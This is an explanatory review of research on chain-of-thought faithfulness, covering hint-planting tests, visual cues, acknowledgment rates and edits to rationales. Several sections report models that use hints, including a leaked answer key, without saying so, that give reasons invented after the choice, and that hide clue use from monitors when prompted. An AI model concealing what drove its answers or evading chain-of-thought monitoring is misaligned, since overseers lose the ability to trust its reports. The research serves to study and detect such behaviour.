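# Chain-of-thought rationales: what they reveal about model reasoning, and when they help or hurt visual perception

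## What a rationale is and what it would have to show

A chain-of-thought rationale is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. It may be two lines of arithmetic, a description of a picture, or pages of trial and correction. People ask for it because it often raises accuracy on problems with several steps, and because it looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether it really is such an account, and whether it still helps on problems that require looking at an image.

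*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the practice its name. The paper placed eight worked examples before each maths word problem, with the steps between question and answer written out. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. After examples that gave only the answers, it answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without them. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier version of the idea, the "scratchpads"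 of Nye and colleagues, which were intermediate computations used mainly for programs.

Wei and colleagues also called the rationale "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in brackets that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Much of the later dispute is about how much this caveat limits the claim.

### How text and images enter the model

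A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a list of numbers called an embedding. From the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so the model's own words become input, just as the user's are. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is part of the input for every later token, as any mistake would be.

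A rationale written before the answer has a mechanical role that an explanation written afterwards lacks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information about each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through it. The argument has limits, most of which they state themselves. It guarantees that some of the needed information is in the text, but not that all of it is there or that a person could read it. It also applies only to problems that need more steps than one pass through the layers allows, and a question such as "which shape is in front?" may well need fewer.

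Early evidence from school arithmetic suggests that the content of the steps matters. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA 137B, a Google model, write a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In a separate test, they had it write the steps after the answer. In both tests, it scored about the same as when it answered without steps.

An image joins the same sequence of tokens. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical design for a vision-language model, that is, a model that takes images and text and writes text:

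1. The software resizes the image so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels.
2. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each square.
3. A small network joins every four neighbouring squares and converts the result to the size of a text embedding.

The newer Qwen3-VL keeps these parts. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. In the Qwen2.5 version, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it, the image vectors simply sit in the context like the embedding of any other token, and the model attends to them while it writes. ("Attending" is the operation by which a Transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one.)

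Models represent an image with a modest number of tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares, then averages them down to 256 tokens. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, lists one token per block of 28 by 28 pixels for the Claude models, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* also counts in patches, with 32 × 32 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. These tokens remain in the model's context, and Anthropic notes that Claude has access even to images from earlier turns of a conversation. So when a rationale gets a picture wrong, the picture was still available to the model, though the model may not have been using it.

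### Two ways of answering

Most of the experiments compare two conditions. In the first the model gives a direct answer, with no rationale before it. A prompt for this, with a picture of two overlapping shapes attached, could run:

> Is the red circle in front of the blue square? (A) Yes (B) No. Reply with the letter only.

In the second condition the model writes its rationale first:

> Is the red circle in front of the blue square? (A) Yes (B) No. Think step by step, then give the letter.

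Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, prompted the model either with "Please generate the answer directly" or with a request to think first "as an internal monologue" and then answer.

Call the image I, the question q, the rationale r and the answer a. A direct answer comes from the distribution P(a | I, q). With a rationale, the model first produces r from P(r | I, q) and then a from P(a | I, q, r). The answer is still conditioned on I, but now also on r, so one can ask how far it depends on each and whether r is true of I.

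Researchers differ in how they collect the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, appends "Answer: (" and takes whichever option letter the model rates as more probable. He does this right after the question in the direct condition and after a rationale of at most 512 tokens in the other. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) first asks the model for an explanation, then asks for the answer in a second request with the explanation still in the context. In the main version, the researchers force the explanation to open with "Let's think step by step."

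Reasoning models complicate the comparison. Developers train them to write long rationales before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes). In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) observe that the models they discuss do this regardless of how the prompt is worded. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was developed from. This is a rougher test because the two differ in training as well as in how much they write. They may also produce different kinds of rationale. Korbak and colleagues argue that a rationale obtained by prompting an ordinary model is under the same pressure to look helpful as any other output. In a reasoning model, training shapes the rationale mostly through the answers it leads to.

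### Plausible, faithful, grounded

People who call rationales "transparent" may mean that they are plausible, faithful, or grounded. A rationale is plausible if it reads well and convinces the reader. It is faithful if it accurately describes what produced the answer. Its statements about an image are grounded if the image supports them.

Faithfulness is the hardest to pin down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break it into four requirements:

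- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really rests on the steps.
- **Completeness:** the rationale leaves out no critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model writes out the Pythagorean theorem, gets 13 cm for the third side, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies the 32 without mentioning that line, the geometry it wrote out is still correct but is no longer the reason for its answer. Barez and colleagues ask only for the causally important computations, not for every internal one.

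The fourth requirement, soundness, is hard to reconcile with the other three. The paper says that a rationale need not strictly be sound, because a model can itself reason badly, but a little later calls all four requirements jointly necessary. The first position seems better, because a faithful report of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning. Sound reasoning on the page also need not be what produced the answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales that ended in correct answers and found faults in only two, which is reassuring about soundness but is little evidence that the answers depended on the rationales.

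Groundedness is easier to check because a checker needs only the image and the sentence. Uppaal and colleagues had AI models split rationales into steps, label each step as perception (a claim about the image) or reasoning, and judge whether the perception steps were true of the image. On 300 samples labeled by two human annotators, the best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with the human labels for step type, but only 0.69 for groundedness. The study also found correct answers after false visual details and wrong answers after accurate descriptions.

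A model can also detect something in an image and still write an account that isn't grounded. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) tested models on pairs of images with several differences between them. GLM-4.5V, an open model, scored 92.5% for detecting differences and 58.3% for the grounding of its written reasoning. Both papers use "faithfulness" for what this report calls groundedness, but the two properties are distinct, and a rationale can have one and completely lack the other.

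For example, suppose a red circle overlaps a blue square. The circle is in front and also lower in the picture. The question is which shape is in front.

| What the model writes | What produced its answer | Plausible? | Grounded? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The square's outline stops where it meets the circle, so the circle is in front." | A habit of picking the lower shape | Yes | Yes | No |
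| "The square covers part of the circle, so the square is in front." | This sentence | Yes, to someone without the picture | No | Yes, for the answer step |
| "sq edge cut at c; c" | This line | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

The first rationale describes the picture correctly and would satisfy almost anyone. To find out whether the model's answer depends on the circle's height, one would have to move the circle higher while leaving it in front, and see whether the answer changes. Zhang found this kind of habit in four of seven small open models. Tested without rationales on scenes where height did not indicate depth, the four followed the rule "lower is closer" on 85% to 96% of questions.

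In the second case, a false sentence about the picture can still explain the answer, because the model may have taken its answer from that sentence. Zhang gives an example from Qwen3-VL-8B in which the probability of the correct option was 0.85 until the model wrote a false statement about the shapes, then fell to 0.00, even though the image was in the context throughout. The statement is worthless as a description of the image, but it explains the last step toward the answer quite well. It does not explain why the model wrote something false. If an unmentioned habit caused the error, the rationale would fail Barez and colleagues' requirement of completeness.

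### Looking and inferring

Rationales help on some kinds of task and hurt on others, and the harm a false sentence can do also depends on the task. A perception task can be answered by looking, such as locating an object, counting, or judging which shape is in front. An inference task, such as a geometry or science problem, takes several more steps after the facts are known.

Jin and colleagues sort twelve tasks into two such groups and give an example from each. In the counting example, a picture contains nine items, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B lists seven objects in its rationale and answers 7. In the mathematics example, four angles on a straight line measure x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picks the wrong option when it answers directly, but when it writes a rationale, it adds the fractions to get 15x/12, sets the sum equal to 180° and correctly finds x = 144°.

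The sorting is debatable in borderline cases. One of their perception tasks shows a sport and asks for a famous man associated with it, which requires recognizing tennis and knowing who John McEnroe is. Even the angle problem begins with reading four labels off a figure. Most real questions combine perception with knowledge or reasoning. Jin and colleagues measured the visual and non-visual parts separately by having another model, o4-mini, break maths problems and logic puzzles into sub-questions, some about the image and some that needed no image. On average, the tested models did about 20% worse on the visual ones. A low score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore be due in large part to poor perception.

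*Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known attempt to bring rationales to images. It used ScienceQA, a set of science questions with human-annotated rationales. One question shows two magnets and asks whether they will attract or repel. The inference is easy once one knows which poles face each other, but finding that out requires looking at the image. The paper's starting model, with about 200 million parameters, received only the text. It wrongly stated that two south poles were closest, correctly inferred from this that the magnets would repel, and so got the answer wrong.

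This text-only model scored 81.63% when trained to answer directly and 69.32% when trained to write a rationale first. False rationales don't account for the whole 12-point drop. A version that wrote the answer before the rationale scored 69.68%, even though its rationales came too late to mislead it. Much of the loss probably came from training such a small model to produce both in a single output.

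The cleaner test used one model to write the rationale and another to read it and answer. Accuracy was 78.57%, still three points lower than when answering directly. The rationales scored 90.73 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording matched the human-written ones, but a single error, such as naming the wrong magnetic pole, could still lead to a wrong answer. In a sample of 50 errors, 56% involved invented content of this sort.

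Adding a caption of the image raised accuracy only to 79.37%. Feeding image features to both models raised it to 85.31% and corrected 60.7% of the errors involving invented content in the sample. The rationales became more accurate, but the answering model also received image features, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from better rationales.

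## Planted hints: what rationales leave out, in text and in images

Researchers can't tell whether a rationale leaves out something that influenced the answer unless they know what influenced it, and for most answers nobody knows. The standard solution is to plant a hint in the prompt, for instance that a professor favours option B, and check whether the model's answer changes to B. If it does, the hint very probably influenced the change, and researchers can then check whether the rationale mentions it.

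Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues didn't suggest an answer. They showed the model worked examples in which the correct option always came first, then asked a new question. Cues of this kind shifted the models' answers, while the rationales gave other reasons. The online essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out a simple chain in which the question produces the rationale and the rationale alone produces the answer, because the cue affected the answer without appearing in the rationale.

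### The test and its score

In its usual form the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with nothing added, and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options as a target, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has moved to the target.
4. Read the rationale in each remaining case, or have another model read it, and count how many mention the hint.

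Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. When the hint is added, the model switches to the hinted option on 60 of them, and 15 of those 60 rationales mention the hint. The acknowledgment rate is 15/60, or 25%, and researchers usually report it as a faithfulness score. The rate excludes the other 140 questions, so a model that follows 4 hints and mentions 1 gets the same 25% as a model that follows 400 and mentions 100.

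Some of the 60 answers would have moved even without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) corrects for this using the answers that move to options other than the target. Suppose 20 answers move to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the target. That is an average of 10 per option, so chance would presumably have moved about 10 to the target as well. Subtracting those leaves 50 moves attributed to the hint, and the corrected score is 15/50, or 30%.

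In general, let p be the share of answers that move to the target, q the share that move to any other option, and n the number of options. The hint accounts for a fraction α = 1 − q/((n − 2)p) of the moves to the target. The corrected score is the raw score divided by α, capped at 100%. Here p = 0.30, q = 0.10, n = 4 and the raw score is 0.25, so α = 0.83 and the corrected score is 0.25/0.83 = 0.30.

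The correction assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the options. A small experiment in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) shows how this assumption can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first try, then got 16 of those right on the second. Its changed answers were concentrated on the correct option, presumably because it could often rule out one or two of the others. If a hint had pointed to the correct answer, the test would have counted those 16 rationales as concealing the hint's influence, even though the answers changed without it. This error is less likely when hints point to wrong answers.

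### Results on text questions

Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in dozens of subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The rationales that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also tested models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and these mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

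How often the model mentioned a hint in its reasoning depended heavily on the kind of hint. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 60% for a professor's opinion and 0% for leaked grading code, and METR got matching results when it repeated the evaluation. METR then changed small details in how it presented the hints with low rates, and the rates proved sensitive to those changes. So the 60% and 0% probably reflect two particular prompts more than a general tendency to mention professors but not code.

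Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1 and several models from late 2025 and early 2026. He asked each of 498 MMLU and GPQA questions once without a hint and six times with different hints toward the same wrong option. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five added text and changed the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 cases.

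| Hint in favour of the wrong option | Answers moved | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keyword search plus three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
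| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The last two columns score the same rationales by different methods. The keyword search counted any phrase such as "professor said" as disclosing the hint, and passed only unclear cases to three judge models. In the other method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The two scores for the professor's opinion differ by 43 points. Most likely, nearly all the rationales mentioned the professor, and about half of those then gave other reasons for the answer. The score depends heavily on whether such a rationale counts as disclosing the hint, which is a matter of definition.

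Young notes, based on the Sonnet column, that hints involving social pressure (the professor and the earlier answer) go unmentioned more often than hints involving rule-breaking, and suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations. The pattern doesn't hold in the other column, where the professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint.

The choice of judge also changes the comparison between models. With Sonnet as the judge, the rates range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Between the two methods, Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth, although Young writes that the ranking is stable. DeepSeek-R1, the only model tested by both Young and Chen and colleagues, scored 74.8% in his study and 39% in theirs. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible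 updates to the model and a more generous judge. A single percentage therefore means very little unless the hints and the judge are reported with it.

Two results are more reliable: every model left out some hints, even on generous readings, and a model's acknowledgment rate gives little indication of how easily hints sway it. Seed-1.6-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 were swayed least, on 22.4% and 20.2% of hinted runs, but they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% and 73.1% of those runs, respectively.

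### The thinking text and the answer text

A reasoning model produces two texts, a long "thinking" text and then an answer for the user, which may include a short explanation of its own. In a second paper on the same runs, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint. With slightly different filtering, he had 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer:

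| | Hint words in the answer text | None in the answer text |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint words in the thinking text** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **None in the thinking text** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

By this count, the thinking text contains a trace of the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer does in about 33%. The share of cases with hint words in the thinking text alone differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used hint words in 93% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers.

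One question was about how many Americans consider uncensored media very important, and the hint claimed that unauthorized access to the answer key had shown B to be correct. GPT-OSS-120B repeated the claim in its thinking text and concluded that it should answer B, but its answer text was only the letter B. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned similarly but told the user that its answer came from the hint.

Young calls the GPT-OSS pattern suppression, which seems too strong for most of the cases. He reports that the answer text was usually just a letter, and the prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer. A one-letter answer omits all reasoning, including any mention of the hint. The worrying cases are the rarer ones where the answer text gives reasons that are absent from the thinking text. On a question about diabetic patients, the hint favoured the option that their catheters are less likely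 to become encrusted. DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained medical reasons for a different option. Its answer text instead justified the hinted option on the grounds that diabetics produce more dilute urine, with fewer of the minerals that encrust catheters. That argument appeared nowhere in the thinking text, and a user could not tell that it came after the choice.

Keyword matching is also imprecise. Young points out that it misses paraphrases. It can also produce false matches, because his lists include everyday words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear by chance in a thinking text of several thousand tokens. The gap between the two texts is too large for false matches to explain all of it, but the 88% figure is probably less exact than it looks.

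### Easy hints and hard hints

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that researchers treat any rationale that does not mention the hint as unfaithful. A Transformer spreads its computation over many parallel operations, so any account of it in a few paragraphs will leave things out. A rationale might omit the hint and still truthfully report other steps that led to the answer. On this view, the test detects incompleteness. Barez and colleagues would call omitting a critical cause unfaithful, and a hint that flips the answer is surely a critical cause, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the omission than about what the test detects.

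*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes one way a rationale could be incomplete without being a sham. Writing a rationale involves many small choices, such as which consideration to raise next or which doubt to pursue. A hint can bias those choices while every sentence remains plausible. The rationale then does lead to the answer, and a reader finds no logical gaps in it, but the model would have reasoned differently without the hint.

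METR's researchers accept that rationales leave things out, and ask when this is a concern. Like Korbak and colleagues, they treat the rationale as working memory. A model can use a hint that reads "the answer is A" without mentioning it, but if the model has to calculate what the hint means, the steps should appear in the text.

To test this, METR made 131 clues of varying difficulty. One harder clue was a programmer's note that the expected answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase, plus 4,002. METR measured a clue's difficulty by asking the model to state the answer at once, with no rationale. A clue counted as trivial if the model's estimated probability of the right number was 99% or more, and as requiring a rationale if it was 1% or less. The three Anthropic clues that METR reused were trivial for every model.

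METR replaced multiple-choice questions with competition-level maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. If the model then answered correctly when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, often ignored the clues and struggled with the maths, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt that pushed them to use any clues they found.

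Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a rationale, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This result is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 25%, because METR's main standard is looser. A rationale passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step of deciphering it. In METR's example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This passes, although the model's account of where the numbers came from is false. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

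METR's second measure is closer to what someone monitoring a model would want. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the maths problem, the rationale and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem honestly. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest ones. On the trivial clues, which the rationales often failed to mention, it still caught 99% on average. Evidently a rationale can leave out the clue and still show that the model used one, for instance because a page of failed attempts ends in a correct number with no explanation.

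METR acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. The runs with clues all used problems the model couldn't solve, while the honest runs all used problems it could, with different prompts. Part of what o3 detected may have been the model's difficulty with the problems. In ordinary use, the honest and dishonest cases would look more alike. METR also had specialists spend 119 hours on prompts meant to make models hide what they were doing. These prompts got models to conceal their use of easy clues but not their working for hard ones. However, prompting is a weak way to elicit this ability, and training might do better.

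In the post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot reports a similar split from replicating an experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When the hints needed computation, even the worst model, Qwen3-32B, followed them without mentioning them only 5 points more often than it would have picked the same answer with no hint. Dhoot sensibly cautions that the models may have ignored the hard hints simply because they couldn't decode them, in which case the result doesn't show whether they would report hints they can use.

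METR argues that a rationale may well fail to reveal some behaviours because they take no working out, such as letting an applicant's sex or race affect the reading of a résumé. METR tested no images, but noticing a mark next to an object takes no written working either. If the argument is right, cues in pictures are among the least likely to be fully reported.

### Cues in the image

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted comparable cues in text and in images in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They used 100 questions about which of two objects, each in a coloured box, is closer to the camera. The text cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects.

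Their version of the test asks each question twice, once with the cue pointing to the right answer and once with it pointing to a wrong one, instead of starting from an unhinted answer. The difference in accuracy between the two forms measures the cue's effect. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers count the pairs that the model gets right only with the helpful cue (a) and only with the misleading one (b), then compute (a − b)²/(a + b). If a = 30 and b = 10, the result is 400/40 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. For the pairs where the answer followed the cue, GPT-4.1 then classified the rationale as relying on the cue, mentioning it but setting it aside, or not mentioning it.

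Rationales from ordinary vision-language models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, almost never mentioned that a cue had influenced the answer, even when its effect was strong. The same was true of two models trained on examples of written reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, reported a cue's influence much more often, though less often for image cues than for text cues. They reported written hints most often and almost never mentioned box thickness or left-right position. The rates for Gemini and o4-mini need some caution because their developers don't release the raw rationales. The researchers instead used OpenAI's summaries for o4-mini and prompted Gemini to write out its reasoning in its answer.

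Another experiment in the paper suggests that difficulty reporting what they see is not the only reason models leave visual cues out of their rationales. In one set of photographs, models have to identify birds as land birds or water birds, and some of the birds are shown in the wrong habitat. All of the models openly used the habitat as evidence at significant rates. In another set, they have to say whether a celebrity is blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in the set, so sex is a useful cue, and it influenced the models' answers. Many rationales mentioned the person's sex, but none gave it as a reason. Both cues are in the picture, so being visual doesn't explain the difference. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models report a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as it does for habitat and for hints, and not when it would look silly or improper. They say they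 have no theory of why this should be so.

The models were also more likely to report a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. Young cites a more extreme case from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Models probably mention a hint more often when it conflicts with their own working because the conflict gives them something to explain.

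Some rationales showed signs of a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In one, the model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded "given these observations" that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue was misleading, so a monitor could treat them as a warning sign. But they were less common with image cues, which are also the cues that rationales mention least.

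### More mentions and more errors

All these studies count how often rationales mention the cue. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that mentions a cue, for example by writing "there is a mark next to option C", is better able to disregard it. For the same pictures, the paper tracked whether the model chose the wrong option that the cue favoured and whether its rationale mentioned the cue.

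Their main experiment used drawings of coloured polygons and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. A typical question asks for the colour of the eight-sided shape. The cue was a set of marks in the image indicating a wrong option, either alone or with a sentence in the prompt supporting the same option. The cues did not change the evidence, so a purple polygon stayed purple. The researchers kept 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without any cue and had given a usable answer to under both conditions.

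| Response on the same 50 scenes | Image cue only | Image cue and text cue |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue, mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue, mentioned none | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, mentioned none | 3 | 1 |

With the image cue alone, the model gave the endorsed wrong answer on 44 scenes (88%). Adding the text cue raised this to 49 (98%) but reduced the unacknowledged errors from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). Counting only unacknowledged errors would therefore suggest a large improvement, even though the model gave the wrong answer slightly more often.

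The rate of unacknowledged errors is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors whose rationales mention no cue. With the image cue this is 0.88 × 40/44 = 0.80, and with both cues it is 0.98 × 6/49 = 0.12. The rate fell even though the model made more errors, because its rationales mentioned a cue in far more of them. A sentence in the prompt is easy to obey and easy to refer to, so adding one can increase both errors and mentions, and a model can mention a suggestion without weighing it against the picture.

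The model also didn't mention the marks more often when it was given both cues. Of its 49 wrong answers in that condition, 35 came with explanations that named only the text cue, three named only the image cue, five named both and six named neither. So 41 didn't mention the image cue, compared with 40 when it was the only cue. Almost all of the improvement was in references to the sentence in the prompt. Rahimiakbar and colleagues never asked the model to identify the marks, so they can't say whether it failed to register them as marks or registered them and left them out of its explanations. The marks did affect its answers. On the full set of 100 polygon scenes, the model got 50 right with no cue, 91 when the marks indicated the correct option and 4 when they indicated a wrong one.

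The researchers repeated the comparison with three other open models and with photographs from the COCO collection in which they had recoloured an object. Each pair of numbers below gives the count with the image cue alone, then with both cues.

| Task | Model | Scenes | Followed the cue | Followed it, mentioned none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
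| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Errors rose in all eight rows. Unacknowledged errors fell in only three, all of them on polygons, so the pattern in the main experiment is not general. On photographs, the text cue produced more errors of both kinds. When Qwen3.5-9B saw polygons with both cues present, all 48 of its rationales mentioned a cue, but the model followed the cue on exactly half of the scenes. A reader therefore could not have used the mention of a cue to work out whether the model had followed it.

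Asking for disclosure didn't reliably help either. In another comparison, the researchers told the models to list the visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's unacknowledged errors fell from six to none, but its total errors stayed at 39. On 65 photographs, its error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors were higher with the instruction in seven, lower in three and unchanged in two. When the text cue came with a warning that an earlier annotator had suggested the answer and might be mistaken, the model followed the cue on 43 of 49 scenes, the same number as with the image cue alone.

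The main result, a rise from 88% to 98%, amounts to five scenes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 18 points, and it includes zero once the researchers adjust for all 24 comparisons of this type. They also chose this comparison as the primary one after the fact. The fall in unacknowledged errors is much more certain, at 68 points with an interval from 56 to 80. These results are enough for the researchers' purpose, which requires only one clear case where unacknowledged errors fall sharply and resistance doesn't improve. The experiment can't show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, because the text cue added strength, repetition and something easy to mention all at once, and nobody has yet varied these separately. A language model did the labelling, but it agreed with the human verdict on 112 of 113 sampled judgments.

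The four models in the main comparison have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran smaller tests, with both cues present, on three closed models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). None is its maker's strongest model. On the recoloured photographs, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on none of 48 scenes and Claude Haiku 5.5 on two of 49. On polygons, each of the three models followed them on between a third and a half of the scenes. Gemini mentioned a cue in all 20 of its polygon errors, and GPT-6 Luna in six of 12. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 items and never mentioned them.

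## Cutting and altering the written steps to see whether the answer depends on them

Planted hints can expose something a rationale leaves out, but they reveal much less about whether its written sentences produced the answer or only accompany it. To test this, researchers edit those sentences and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

### Four edits

The standard edits come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model whose rationales averaged only four sentences. In one question, the model had to work out what share of an invented people, the Huhulians, have at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 7.2% and chose option D.

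| Edit | If the answer or accuracy changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Early answering:** cut the rationale after some sentence and ask for the answer at once | The model still needed the missing sentences | The model could already give its answer, so the rest came after the fact |
| **Mistake insertion:** make one sentence false and let the model continue from there | The model relied on that sentence | The model ignored the sentence, or noticed the mistake |
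| **Paraphrase:** reword the opening and let the model continue | The wording carried something that the plain meaning did not | The benefit isn't hidden in the wording |
| **Filler:** replace the rationale with dots and compare accuracy with a direct answer | If accuracy rises, the extra tokens help by themselves, through work the model doesn't write down | Extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit |

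In the TV question, the answer clearly depended on the text. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model continued from there and got 6%. That was not an option, so it chose C, 4.67%, although D was slightly closer.

How often this happened varied widely between tasks. The full rationale changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues combined the results for all possible cuts by plotting the share of unchanged answers against the share of the rationale kept, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means cutting never changed the answer. AQuA scored 0.44, a set of logic questions called LogiQA scored 0.26, and the easiest science set scored 0.02. Inserting mistakes into the rationale produced almost the same ranking of tasks.

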